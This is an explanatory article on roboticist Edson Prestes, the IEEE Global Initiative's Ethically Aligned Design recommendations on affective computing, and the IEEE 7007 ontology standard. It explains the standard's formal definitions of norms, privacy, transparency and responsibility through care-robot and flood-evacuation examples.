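# Edson Prestes and the IEEE's work on ethical standards for robots and AI

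## Edson Prestes and his part in the IEEE Global Initiative

Edson Prestes is a Brazilian roboticist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre. He chairs the working group behind IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard that defines ethical terms for robots in formal logic. He also belongs to the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a volunteer programme launched in 2016 to write recommendations on the ethics of AI and robots. He served as a committee member and held none of the programme's leading posts. Whole committees signed the programme's texts.

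Prestes earned his first degree in computer science at the Federal University of Pará in 1996, and his master's and doctorate at UFRGS in 1999 and 2003. According to his UFRGS page, he is now a full professor there and heads the Phi Robotics Research Group. According to his biography in *Focus Period Halmstad University 2026*, a page from the Swedish research network ELLIIT, he joined a United Nations panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics in 2020, and has since left both.

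### The IEEE, standards and ontologies

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries, according to its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). Its Standards Association runs the process by which volunteer committees, called working groups, write technical standards. IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society (RAS) is the professional society for roboticists and sponsors robotics standards.

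A standard defines terms, requirements or procedures precisely enough that a manufacturer can claim to meet them and somebody else can check the claim. It also needs formal approval. A report of recommendations doesn't have to meet either condition. The IEEE published the Initiative's report under a Creative Commons licence, left organisations free to adopt any part of it, and expected some of the content to enter standards development later. Both kinds of document are soft law, which guides conduct without being legally binding.

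Some standards contain an ontology, which is an explicit, machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. Its axioms are logical statements that limit how a person or a program may interpret the terms. Two invented lines show the idea:

- CareRobot(x) → Robot(x): every care robot is a robot.
- Robot(x) → not Person(x): no robot is a person.

The first line classifies care robots as robots, and the second specifies that no robot is a person. A program with both lines can infer that no care robot is a person.

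### The Global Initiative and its report

The IEEE launched the Global Initiative in April 2016. It described the programme's aim as getting past both "paranoia" and "uncritical admiration" about the technology. Members were to write a report called *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) and propose standards projects based on it.

Over a hundred people worked on the first draft, which appeared on 13 December 2016 with eight chapters. The IEEE invited public comment and received more than two hundred pages. By the second draft, in December 2017, the initiative had more than 250 members and the document had five more chapters. The number of issues and candidate recommendations had grown from over 80 to over 120.

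The first edition, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, followed in 2019. Its authors preferred "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) to "AI", which they found vague. For reasons of timing the edition went out without chapters on autonomous weapons, on extended reality, and on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, although the 2016 draft had covered weapons and superintelligence. It opens with eight general principles:

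1. Human rights: A/IS respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights.
2. Well-being: makers treat increased human well-being as a primary criterion of success.
3. Data agency: people can access and securely share their data and keep control of their identity.
4. Effectiveness: makers and operators provide evidence that a system is fit for its purpose.
5. Transparency: the basis of a particular decision is always discoverable.
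6. Accountability: a system provides an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
7. Awareness of misuse: makers guard against all potential misuses and risks.
8. Competence: makers specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation needs, and operators adhere to it.

Several of these principles are very demanding. Later in the same volume, one of the Initiative's committees conceded that some machine-learning systems are so mathematically complex that they defy common-sense explanation, which is hard to reconcile with "always discoverable". A one-sentence principle also gives engineers no way to measure how far a product falls short. The Initiative relied mainly on its standards projects to turn the principles into something testable. There were fourteen of these projects by 2019, and they make up the IEEE 7000 series, which includes IEEE 7007.

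The programme continues in 2026 as Global Initiative 2.0, which its executive committee agreed on in 2023. IEEE describes a planned report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", based on the idea that developers should design safety in from the outset instead of mainly mitigating risks. Members are also exploring another family of standards for generative AI and large language models. The other plans are toolkits for industry and government, a community of "AI Safety Champions", and a campaign to make the 7000 series better known. IEEE's description does not mention a finished toolkit or a new standard.

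### The two committees

On his UFRGS page, Prestes writes that he is proud to have been part of the team behind the 2016 document. The Affective Computing chapter, which he is usually associated with, first appeared in the 2017 draft, so he cannot mean that chapter. IEEE's membership lists from December 2016 explain his statement, since they include him on two committees, one of which already had a chapter in the 2016 draft.

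That committee was Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems, where Prestes was one of 25 members under co-chairs AJung Moon and Francesca Rossi. Its chapter set out three steps for designers: identify the norms of the community the system will affect, implement them in the system, and evaluate whether the result fits the community. The Affective Computing committee was new and had published only a two-page description with sample issues. It planned to bring text to a meeting in June 2017.

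Prestes stayed on both committees. In the 2019 edition, IEEE thanks 21 contributors to the Affective Computing chapter and 41 to the one on embedding values, and only Prestes, Laurence Devillers and John Sullins are on both lists. Prestes is not among the officers or members of the executive committee, or the committee chairs. Sullins and Joanna Bryson chaired Affective Computing, which Bryson had earlier led with Ronald Arkin. The short biography in Carnegie Council's *Edson Prestes* also describes him as a member of the Initiative, and as chair of the 7007 working group. The committees signed their chapters collectively, so no recommendation can safely be attributed to Prestes personally.

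His research group explained its interest in the subject on *RobotEthics*, a UFRGS project page that lists Prestes as a member of the affective committee. The group worries about robots replacing human company. It argues that small children need human interaction for their cognitive development and that elderly people who lack it may develop dementia sooner. The page cites no studies for either claim, so it is better evidence of the group's motives than of how robots affect people.

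### What the Affective Computing chapter recommends

Affective systems are machines that sense, model or display emotions, moods, attitudes or personality, typically companion robots and care robots. The committee's first full text was *Affective Computing*, a chapter of the IEEE's December 2017 draft. It came with a notice that the recommendations were committee members' informed opinions and did not represent a position of the IEEE.

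Most of the opening section is about cultural differences in manners. An affective system's knowledge base should include the norms of the culture where it will operate, because the same behaviour reads differently from place to place. Small talk seems friendly in some communities but insincere in others, and a thumbs-up, which means approval in many countries, is an insult in some. Norms for personal distance and eye contact also vary, and a system that learned facial expressions from one culture's data may misread faces in another. In 2019 the committee added that engineers should be able to switch culturally specific "add-ons" on and off.

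The recommendation on values was harder, and the committee weakened it in stages. In 2016 it wanted affective systems to have values "not different from those of the society where they are inserted". In 2017 it wanted a system to detect differences between its own values and those of the people around it, and to adapt its ethical values to theirs as society changed. In 2019 it still wanted systems to detect differences, but to adapt only "where appropriate", and to the norms of their users. The committee also became more careful about evidence. In 2017 it stated that long-term contact with culturally insensitive machines could alter how people interact. In 2019 it said this was not yet known and asked for research.

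The two texts mostly agree on manipulation. Both allow a machine to nudge people, or subtly influence their behaviour, only if they have explicitly opted in, and both call for extra protection for children and other vulnerable groups. In 2019 the committee added that nudging must not become coercive, that users should be able to learn how, why and by whom they were nudged, and that nobody should collect data on a person's susceptibility to nudges without consent. Neither version resolves the difficulty that nudging, as the 2017 text describes it, alters behaviour implicitly, so a nudge that people can recognise and inspect may stop working.

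The position on deception changed in the opposite direction. In 2017 the committee accepted deception that benefits the person deceived, for example in search and rescue or in the care of children and elderly people, provided that the designer justified it, an outside authority approved it, and the user had opted in. The 2019 version changed "is acceptable" to "may be acceptable", kept the requirement for outside approval, and dropped the opt-in condition. The committee gave no reason for dropping it, but it may have been because a person trapped under rubble could hardly opt in.

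The 2017 draft also had a long passage on sex robots, in which the committee recommended regulating them in accordance with cultural norms and opposed a ban. For the first edition, in 2019, the committee renamed the section from "When Systems Become Intimate" to "When Systems Care" and excluded intimate robots for therapeutic and personal use from its scope. It kept the draft's recommendation that lawmakers reconsider the laws on personal imagery, but replaced the reference to robot sexuality with one to "caring A/IS".

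Both versions state that commercial systems should not be legal persons and that sellers should not market them as persons. Buyers should be able to see, at least at the point of sale and in the documentation, that the system is a designed artefact. The reasoning is that synthetic emotions help people work with a machine but also invite misplaced trust, because people may not realise that engineers can isolate or remove those emotions. In 2017 the committee also argued that there is no coherent sense in which engineers can make such a machine suffer, since they could design any such feeling out. This shows only that careful engineers could avoid building a machine that suffers; careless ones might still build one. The 2019 wording is narrower and refers only to suffering "emotional loss". The marketing advice does not depend on whether such machines can suffer.

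### When a local norm conflicts with human rights

Suppose a clinic installs a reception robot in a town where, by custom, a husband answers for his wife. Under the 2016 formula, the robot should share the town's values, so it would speak to the husband. Under the 2019 recommendation, it would notice the expectation and adapt "where appropriate", but the Affective Computing committee gave no test for when adapting is appropriate. The committee wrote that affective systems need to respect the values of the cultures around them whether or not universal ethical principles exist, which does not resolve the conflict. Its section on caring systems rules out designs that contribute to gender or racial inequality, but that rule covers intimate systems, and a robot receptionist is not obviously one.

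Human rights are the first general principle in the first edition. The Embedding Values committee, on which Prestes also sat, held that universal rights must limit which norms anyone implements in a particular community, though they are not enough to determine how a machine should behave there. It also wanted research into local norms to represent vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one. In the clinic, that means asking the wives too, and their answers might show that the custom has less support than the husbands think.

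In a related example from the committee, a racist user demands that a robot use derogatory language about certain social groups. The robot has to resist because the community's norms override one user's preferences. The case is harder when the community itself holds the offending norm. The committee expected that local laws and norms would often prevail, but that "in some cases the community may have to be persuaded" to accept systems that put international law or humanitarian principles above racist or sexist practices.

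These positions are hard to reconcile. If rights must constrain the norms, the designer leaves out the husband rule whatever the town thinks, but if the town has to be persuaded, it can presumably refuse. The first reading seems better because the human rights principle contains no exception for custom. However, it puts the burden on designers, since coding human rights directly into a system may be difficult or impossible, according to the general principles chapter.

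The robot speaks to the patient on that reading. It documents the conflict, and its makers keep the explanation ready for users, the community and outside evaluators, as the committee recommended for every conflict of norms. The committee's only guidance for a town that still objects was that democratic processes may need to be developed, which it said it could not present in detail.

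## How his robotics standards committees led to IEEE 7007

Before the Global Initiative existed, Prestes was vice-chair of the RAS working group on Ontologies for Robotics and Automation (ORA). In 2015 the group published IEEE 1872-2015, *Standard Ontologies for Robotics and Automation*, a set of definitions that Prestes helped to write. He describes it on his UFRGS page as the first RAS standard. That year the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) gave the group its Emerging Technology Award and gave Prestes a plaque for his work as vice-chair.

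### A common vocabulary for robots

Robot makers use ordinary words in different senses. One supplier may call a welding arm a robot, while another uses the word for the arm together with its conveyor belt. Programs that exchange data can't clear this up in conversation as engineers can, so somebody has to define the word beforehand.

IEEE 1872-2015 contains a core ontology called CORA and, as IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* puts it, other ontologies that "give support" to it. These cover matters such as robot parts and positions. CORA's main terms build on one another:

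- Robot: a device that is also an agent, built to act in the physical world in order to accomplish one or more tasks. A person or a program may direct its actions.
- Robot group: several robots organised to achieve at least one common goal.
- Robotic system: one or more robots together with the devices that support their work.
- Robotic environment: a physical setting equipped with a robotic system.

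By these definitions, the welding arm is a robot, and the arm with its conveyor is a robotic system. A chatbot is not a robot because it doesn't act physically. CORA also treats autonomy as a role that a robot plays in a particular process, so the same drone can be remote-controlled during take-off and fully autonomous afterwards.

The White House's 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* cited the standard as an example of one relevant to AI. According to the passage, which Prestes reproduces on his page, the standard allows "unambiguous knowledge transfer among humans, robots, and other artificial systems". The passage describes the standard's purpose but gives no example of a robot that used it.

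CORA has no terms for norms, consent or blame. Two care robots could use it to share a definition of a robot, but not to represent whether one of them had broken a rule.

### From project approval to award

An IEEE standard begins with a project authorisation request, a form that sets out the title, scope and sponsor. According to IEEE (2021), the request for 7007 was approved on 18 May 2017, with RAS as the sponsoring society. Prestes became chair of the working group and still held the post in late 2026. IEEE RAS's *RAS Standard receives IEEE-SA Emerging Technology Award!* lists the other officers as Sandro Fiorini, vice-chair; Mike Houghtaling and Babita Ramlal, technical editors; and Paulo Gonçalves, secretary.

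RAS sponsors its standards through a Standing Committee for Standards Activities. The committee works with researchers, industry and other standards bodies, and sits under the society's Industrial Activities Board, according to IEEE RAS's *Standards Activities*. Prestes lists himself as vice-chair of the committee and an associate vice president of the board, but gives no dates for either post. If he was vice-chair while 7007 was being drafted, he was an officer of both the group that wrote the standard and the committee that sponsored it. A separate body, the IEEE SA Standards Board, made the final decision.

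The working group's members lived in different countries and worked in different fields. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023), which describes the finished standard, had eleven authors, who lived in seven countries and included lawyers, computer scientists and roboticists. To organise the work, the group devised a method called the Robotic Standard Development Life Cycle, or ROSADev. *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* (Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as agile, collaborative and iterative. Agile methods come from software development, where a team works in short rounds and revises the product after each one.

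Members decided which concepts each subject needed, worked out how those concepts depended on one another, and expressed the result in formal logic. This kind of work suits repeated rounds because writing a definition in logic often exposes an ambiguity that nobody noticed in the English. For example, a lawyer and a programmer may both accept a sentence about "responsibility" and then find that they disagree about who can bear it.

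Houghtaling and colleagues describe two further decisions that kept the task manageable. The group divided the field into four subjects: norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and ethical violations. It also decided what a system has to represent before considering how any particular product would do so, so the definitions did not depend on any one robot or programming platform. Members analysed the field using four example cases, which the standard includes.

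The group put the draft through worldwide review in 2021. The Standards Board approved it on 23 September, and the IEEE published it on 12 November, about four and a half years after the project began. Anyone can download the standard free through an IEEE access programme.

The working group then won the same IEEE SA award that ORA had received in 2015, this time for "developing an innovative ontological standard on the ethics of artificial intelligence". The IEEE SA also publishes the standard, so the award is good evidence of the group's reputation within the IEEE but does little to show whether robot makers use its work.

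### A member of two families

IEEE 7007 took its subject from the Global Initiative and its form from the RAS ontologies. In the *Executive Summary* of the December 2017 draft of EAD, the Initiative called the report and its own members the "inspiration" for the 7000 series. The series then had eleven projects, P7000 to P7010, with working groups that anyone could join for free.

The Initiative inspired the projects, but established IEEE committees sponsored them. Projects on student data, employer data and personal AI agents were approved in March 2017, all under committees of the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE SA, 2017). RAS sponsored the projects on ethical ontologies and nudging. The projects also shared people with the Initiative. The authorisation form for the nudging project, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), came from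 John Havens, the Initiative's executive director. The project's first chair was Laurence Devillers, who served with Prestes on both of his EAD committees.

By 2023 the Initiative had led to six published standards, according to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023). Besides 7007, they covered ethical design, transparency, data privacy, employers' use of data, and effects on human well-being. The series is still growing. IEEE SA's (2026) list of decisions for June to September includes a new standard on AI literacy, 7015-2026, and a new project on safety and trust in relationships between people and robots, including those that deal with children.

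Houghtaling and colleagues present 7007 as an extension of the RAS standard IEEE 1872-2015. IEEE RAS announced the approval of 7007 in *RAS Standards in the News!*, together with that of 1872.2, which adds concepts for autonomous robots to the 2015 standard. In the same line, 1872.1 covers the representation of robot tasks, and the P1872.3 project deals with reasoning across several robots.

In *From Ontology Conformance to Admissible Reconfiguration*, Osmani (2026) argues that this line of ontology standards makes descriptions of robots well formed but supplies no general test of whether a robot still provides the same service after somebody changes it. If a hospital moved a delivery robot to another ward and gave it new software, the robot's description could remain consistent even though the robot no longer did what the hospital had approved. Osmani offers his own framework as the remedy.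 He doesn't discuss 7007, but the objection seems to apply there too, because using the word "norm" consistently doesn't guarantee that a robot will keep following the same norms after an update.

### How 7007 differs from its neighbours

Winfield and Studley divide technical standards into five types: specifications, test methods, procedures, guidelines and definitions. Typically, a product or organisation can conform to, or be measured against, only the first three. IEEE 7007 is mainly a standard of definitions, although the IEEE suggests that developers can also use it as a guideline. Other standards in the 7000 series serve different purposes, which can be seen in the example of a robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine.

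IEEE 7000-2021 would give the robot's maker a design process. Sarah Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of its working group, sets out the steps with a co-author in Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*:

1. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the company and a broad group of stakeholders through three questions. They ask which values the robot would help or harm if many people used it, how it would affect users' character over time, and which values the team considers too important to lose. Where a culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.
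2. The team groups the answers around core values, such as independence, and uses law and philosophy to fill in what the stakeholders missed.
3. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank these groups of values. Their criteria include whether the robot is good for society and whether it treats people merely as a means.
4. The team turns the values into written requirements, with measurable thresholds where possible, and then into features of the robot or duties for the company's staff.

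Students who used the questions for a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote.

Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to start without a ready-made list of principles. They describe students who analysed a shop's system for tracking the location of older customers. Those who had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, who hadn't read the list but had talked to customers in the shop, found that helpfulness mattered most. Only one group had met the customers, so the comparison can't show that the list caused the difference. The process still considers privacy, because the ranking has to take account of law and existing ethical guidelines.

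An assessor can check whether the company followed these steps and met its own thresholds, but two companies could pass this check and build robots that respond very differently when a patient refuses a pill. The standard is active. IEEE SA announced it in September 2021 in *IEEE Launches New Standard to Address Ethical Concerns During Systems Design*, and it became a joint international standard with ISO and IEC in 2022.

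IEEE 7001-2021, also active, covers the transparency of robots themselves. It sets levels from zero to five for different audiences, such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. At level three, the user can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at level four, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A tester can ask these questions and check whether the robot answers. IEEE 7007 defines the terms needed to describe such an exchange, including "explanation" and "audience", but has no scale of this kind. Houghtaling and colleagues call IEEE 7007's definition of transparency the first in an ontology.

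P7008, on nudging, would cover how the robot tries to persuade a reluctant patient. Prestes's Affective Computing committee wanted to allow nudges only when people had opted in. An early project page, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, defined them as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. The P7008 group planned to map out typical nudges. IEEE RAS's *Wanted*, a call for volunteers, promised an ethical framework based on "informed, non-coerced choice", which is close to the committee's position.

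The project has since moved towards the approach of IEEE 7000. According to its summary, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* describes processes for design, monitoring and evaluation, and requires organisations to produce evidence that they took adequate steps to prevent harm. This would give an auditor more to examine than a catalogue of nudges would. The summary does not mention opting in, though the full text might.

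P7008 was still unfinished in 2026, nine years after IEEE approved the project, and it now has a competitor. ISO and IEC have a draft standard on AI-enhanced nudging, which DIN, the German standards body, opened for public comment from July to September 2026, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### P7007.1 and the risks of AI

Prestes's working group has now begun a second standard, P7007.1. IEEE SA (2026) listed it among the projects newly authorised in May and June 2026, again with RAS as sponsor. The group plans a set of ontologies that define, characterise and classify the risks of using AI systems. The ontologies are meant to cover physical and non-physical harms and their sources before, during and after deployment.

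P7007.1 covers more than robotics, including AI software that controls no robot. It would cover a medical chatbot, for example, which CORA would not classify as a robot. Yet under the IEEE description, every definition and relationship in P7007.1 must comply with those in IEEE 7007, which the group wrote for robotics and automation. The new project will therefore show how well those definitions work outside those fields. Where one fits badly, the group will have to work around it or revise IEEE 7007.

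A classification of risks would help a manufacturer, a hospital and a regulator be sure they mean the same hazard. They couldn't use it alone to determine how likely the hazard is or how much of the risk to accept, and neither task is in the published scope.

P7007.1 was still a project in late 2026. If it takes as long as its parent standard, IEEE 7007, the IEEE will publish it around the end of 2030. IEEE 7007 will itself lose active status unless it is revised by September 2031, because the IEEE removes standards from active status after ten years without a revision.

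## How IEEE 7007 expresses ethical terms in logic

The core of IEEE 7007, which runs to 119 pages, is a set of five linked ontologies called ERAS, short for ethically driven robotics and automation systems. A small top-level ontology supplies general concepts, and the other four use them to define the terms of a particular subject:

- Top-level ontology: general kinds of thing, such as agents, situations, processes, events and plans.
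- Norms and ethical principles: the rules and laws on how an agent should or should not act, and the plans and actions by which it follows them.
- Data privacy and protection: personal data, the organisations that control it, and people's consent to its use.
- Transparency and accountability: explanations of a system's behaviour, their audience and the data behind them.
- Ethical violation management: broken norms, their detection and the assignment of responsibility.

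The top-level ontology has separate categories for things that everyday language may call by the same name. If a care robot fails to give a dose of medicine, "the incident" may mean the missed dose, the report about it or the inquiry that follows. Prestes and colleagues classify the violation as an event, the report as an information artefact and the inquiry as a social process. A program with these categories can represent a violation that nobody has reported yet.

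The working group limited this ontology to what the other four need and did not intend it for other purposes. Developers can connect the four to a different general ontology if they already have one. They also have to add a lower layer of terms for their product, such as "ward" or "dose".

### What the formal notation adds

IEEE 7007 defines every term in plain English and uses diagrams to show how the main terms connect, but the binding definitions are in Common Logic Interchange Format (CLIF), a plain-text notation for first-order logic. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some".

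Take the definition of personal data, which Houghtaling and colleagues describe as an information artefact that is about some person. In CLIF syntax it could look like this (an illustration with simplified names, not the standard's own wording):

```
(forall (x)
  (if (PersonalData x)
      (and (InformationArtefact x)
           (exists (p)
             (and (Person p) (About x p))))))
```

In English: if anything is personal data, then it is an information artefact, and there is at least one person whom it is about.

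Writing the definition this way shows that the English leaves open whether everything about somebody is personal data. The lines above mean only that all personal data is about somebody. Houghtaling and colleagues count any digital file with information about a person as personal data, so capturing their view would take "iff" ("if and only if") in place of "if".

A program can also draw conclusions from the formal version and detect contradictions in it, but it can't settle every borderline case. No axiom determines whether a blurred photograph of a crowd is "about" the people in it, so somebody has to decide that before entering the photograph in a database.

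The IEEE warns that readers need a minimal knowledge of formal logic to understand the axioms. Lawyers and ethicists without it have to rely on the English definitions, which are not the binding ones.

### A missed dose of medicine

Houghtaling and colleagues illustrate the ontologies with several examples of robots that handle medicine. These examples can be combined into one case, in which a hospital care robot fails to give a patient a dose at the prescribed time.

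The robot has a set of plans, and an ethical theory, such as a theory of medical duty, limits which ones the robot may use. The robot represents its surroundings as a situation (it is eight o'clock and a dose is due) and selects a plan that suits that situation. The plan's actions, such as fetching the medicine and handing it over, should satisfy the norms the theory prescribes. The norm here is non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm.

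A missed dose doesn't necessarily break that norm. ERAS has a category called "action rationale" for the justification of an action. If an elderly patient refuses the medicine, the principle of autonomy could be the robot's rationale for accepting the refusal.

Now the head nurse asks the robot why the patient did not get the medicine. In the terms of the transparency ontology, the nurse is the audience and the missing dose is a "transparency concern". The robot selects an explanation plan, which determines what to explain and how. It can use three kinds of data:

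- Intrinsic data come from the robot or describe it, such as logs of its actions and conversations. They might show that another nurse cancelled the order.
- Extrinsic data describe the outside world. They might show that the medicine was out of stock.
- Provenance data record where the other data came from, such as an inventory file or a nurse's log, and help the head nurse judge how far to trust the explanation.

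The patient's medication record is health data, so the privacy ontology also applies. It has terms for the hospital as data controller, its access policy and the patient's consent. Whether the head nurse may see the record depends on that policy and on local law. Prestes and colleagues quote the standard's warning that users are responsible for keeping up with privacy law, which changes quickly and varies from place to place.

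If the logs show that nobody cancelled the order, the medicine was in stock and the patient did not refuse it, an "ethical behaviour monitor" can detect a norm violation. The monitor can be a component of the robot, another robot or a person, and in the published example it is a human operator. The violation leads to responsibility ascription, in which an authority assigns responsibility for breaking the norm.

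The authority has to justify its decision, which it can base on the facts, the chain of causes, the applicable legal or ethical obligations, and each agent's accountability. Accountability depends on factors such as role, knowledge and capabilities. In the example, someone assembled a component incorrectly, the component caused a malfunction, and the authority holds the company that designed the robot responsible. If the broken norm is a law, a liability sanction may follow.

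Bad assembly seems a better reason to blame the robot's builder than its designer, unless one company was both. A program could use ERAS to record a finding against either company. The ontology has a place for the authority's reasons but no test of whether they are good. It also allows shared responsibility, for instance between the robot's designers and the people who delivered and configured it.

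### A rule for evacuations

Houghtaling and colleagues turn only one of their examples into explicit rules. In that example, a robot assistant advises human teams during a flood, subject to two norms. Sending emergency services to an area at high risk of flooding is obligatory, and evacuating people into an unsafe area is forbidden.

They wrote both norms in the Semantic Web Rule Language, which expresses if-then rules. In words, the prohibition works as follows.

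If:

- an area is unsafe,
- that area is the destination of an evacuation, and
- a prohibition called "safe evacuation" constrains that evacuation,

then the prohibition becomes "activated" and the evacuation becomes "disabled".

With shortened names, the same rule is:

Unsafe(a) ∧ Destination(e, a) ∧ Constrains(n, e) → Activated(n) ∧ Disabled(e)

Here *a* is the area, *e* the evacuation and *n* the prohibition, and ∧ means "and". Suppose the robot is evaluating a sports field as a refuge and its database lists the field as unsafe. All three conditions hold, so the program adds to the database that the prohibition is active and the evacuation to the field is disabled. The robot should then recommend somewhere else. It only advises the team, so the rule can't prevent people from going to the field.

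The rule depends on accurate flood data. In an invented variation, the field is under water but nobody has entered it as unsafe. The first condition is missing, so the rule has no effect. The program doesn't conclude that the field is safe, but the robot may still send people there if a developer has programmed it to recommend any evacuation that is not disabled.

In the other variation, the norms conflict. Emergency crews can reach a flooded village only by a narrow road, which is full of residents, and the only place to move the residents is the unsafe field. Clearing the road would break the prohibition, but leaving the residents there would break the duty to send help. ERAS has a category, "ethical dilemma", for cases where norms conflict or no option is clearly acceptable. A program can therefore record that the robot faces a dilemma and list the norms involved.

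Recording the dilemma doesn't resolve it, because ERAS contains no ranking of norms. Houghtaling and colleagues write that a system built on ERAS could answer questions about which dilemmas it faces and how to address them, but the second answer would have to come from priorities that a developer, hospital, rescue service or government supplied. Without those priorities, the published rule would still disable the evacuation. The prohibition would probably take precedence by default, although nobody had decided that it should.

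The flood scenario comes from Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, who built software that does choose between plans, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015). BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, a common way of designing software agents. Their version of the prohibition is:

⟨F evacuate(X, Y), ¬safe(Y), safe(Y)⟩

It is forbidden (F) to evacuate people from X to Y. The prohibition starts when Y is not safe and ends when Y is safe again. The rule that Houghtaling and colleagues describe has no such end condition, so a developer would have to add another way to lift the prohibition when the water goes down.

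In the example that Meneguzzi and colleagues work through, area 1 needs evacuating, and closing it off makes area 2 unsafe. Help has to come from a nearby area, which means area 2, 3 or 4. The available plan allows six combinations of a refuge and a source of help:

| Refuge | Help comes from | Avoids the unsafe refuge? | Sends help from nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | No | Yes |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | No | Yes |
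| Area 2 | Area 5 | No | No |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Yes | No |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Yes | No |

The only combination that complies with both norms is for the agent to send residents to area 3 and bring help from area 4. If no plan complied, the software could selectively break a norm to reach its goal. Meneguzzi and colleagues also describe how to detect norms that directly contradict each other, but leave resolving these conflicts to other work.

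### Why a robot acting alone cannot be responsible

ERAS leaves the choice of norms to its users, but it does restrict who can bear responsibility for breaking them. Prestes and colleagues describe three parts to the restriction:

- An autonomous system can never be responsible for breaking a legal norm.
- An autonomous system acting alone can't be responsible for breaking any norm, legal or ethical.
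- An autonomous system can share responsibility for certain ethical violations if it belongs to a team that humans direct and its own action caused the violation.

The axioms contain this restriction, so a program that applied them could reject a record naming a robot as legally liable.

The legal argument is that law governs human conduct. A robot has no legal personality, so it can't sue, be sued or be punished by a court. Companies aren't human either, but they have legal personality because people work in them and represent them. Ulgen, a law scholar who helped to write the standard, develops this argument in *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI* (2021). Ulgen accepts that the legal personality of humans may be as much a social construct as that of companies, but considers it a crucial difference that a company has people in it and a robot operating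 on its own does not.

The moral argument is that a robot can't tell right from wrong, and that nobody can wrong it or impose a sanction that matters to it. Ulgen holds that moral agency requires consciousness and freedom of action, and that responsibility has no purpose without effective sanctions. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* defends a less strict concept, in which artificial moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. On that view, a robot's actions could be morally good or bad even though the robot wasn't responsible for them. The restriction in ERAS could still be justified, because it concerns responsibility, but its defenders would have to rely less on the claim that robots aren't moral agents.

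Both arguments assume that a responsible human can be found, since people design, build and deploy every robot. Some philosophers doubt this. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) discusses Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who can't fully predict the weapon's actions, or the commander, whose orders don't fully determine them. Nor does it make sense to blame the weapon, since it can't suffer punishment.

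Nyholm replies that unpredictability doesn't excuse people, because anyone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. This reply works well for a hospital that installs a robot it knows to be unreliable. It is less convincing where nobody had reason to expect the fault, and Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could arise if people lost control of a robot altogether. Human involvement in making a robot therefore doesn't guarantee that somebody is to blame for everything it does.

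### Does the exception for teams make sense?

The exception for human-directed teams is hard to reconcile with the moral argument. A care robot supervised by a nurse still doesn't know right from wrong, and a sanction still means nothing to it. If these are reasons not to hold the robot responsible when it works alone, they also apply when it works in a team.

The comparison with companies doesn't help much. A team of nurses and robots includes people who can act and answer for it, so perhaps the team as a whole can be responsible, as a company can. But it doesn't follow that the robot is responsible, just as a delivery van isn't responsible for an accident merely because the company that owns it is.

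ERAS already has a term, "event causation", for a robot's part in what went wrong. It identifies the actor, the action and the resulting violation. The working group may have meant only this by "responsibility", but using that word for the same thing would create the kind of ambiguity that the standard is supposed to remove. It could also do harm. If a hospital assigned a third of the responsibility for a missed dose to its robot, nobody would have to answer for that third.

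Nyholm and a critic have debated a closely related question, though neither discusses IEEE 7007. Nyholm argues that robots under human supervision collaborate with people, but that the people are responsible. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is to blame for starting and directing the robbery. Similarly, a person who supervises a self-driving car may be responsible for how it drives, or its makers may be if they monitor and update it.

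Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, objects that supervision isn't enough for collaboration. Two people who go for a walk together act jointly, unlike two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Köhler argues that current AI lacks the capacities to act jointly, and compares a supervised robot to an animal that somebody uses as an instrument, where the user is responsible for the outcome. Nyholm and Köhler disagree about whether a robot can be a member of a team, but on both accounts only humans are responsible.

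Houghtaling and colleagues write that ERAS also allows different levels of responsibility for autonomous systems, depending on how mature a government's regulation of technology is. This adds to the difficulty, because better regulation would not give a robot a conscience. Such a scale might make sense for legal responsibility, since a country can change its laws on robots, but ERAS completely rules out responsibility for robots in cases of legal violations.

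### What the standard leaves to developers

IEEE 7007 doesn't prescribe an ethical theory or any particular norms. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that stops whenever it detects movement nearby. They describe even this robot as selecting plans under a duty-based ethics, which its designers put in the code. By that standard, a robot with a simple safety cut-out may count as "ethical". A developer could use the same terms to describe a robot that follows cruel norms, because the ontology represents how an agent relates to its norms but not whether those norms are good.

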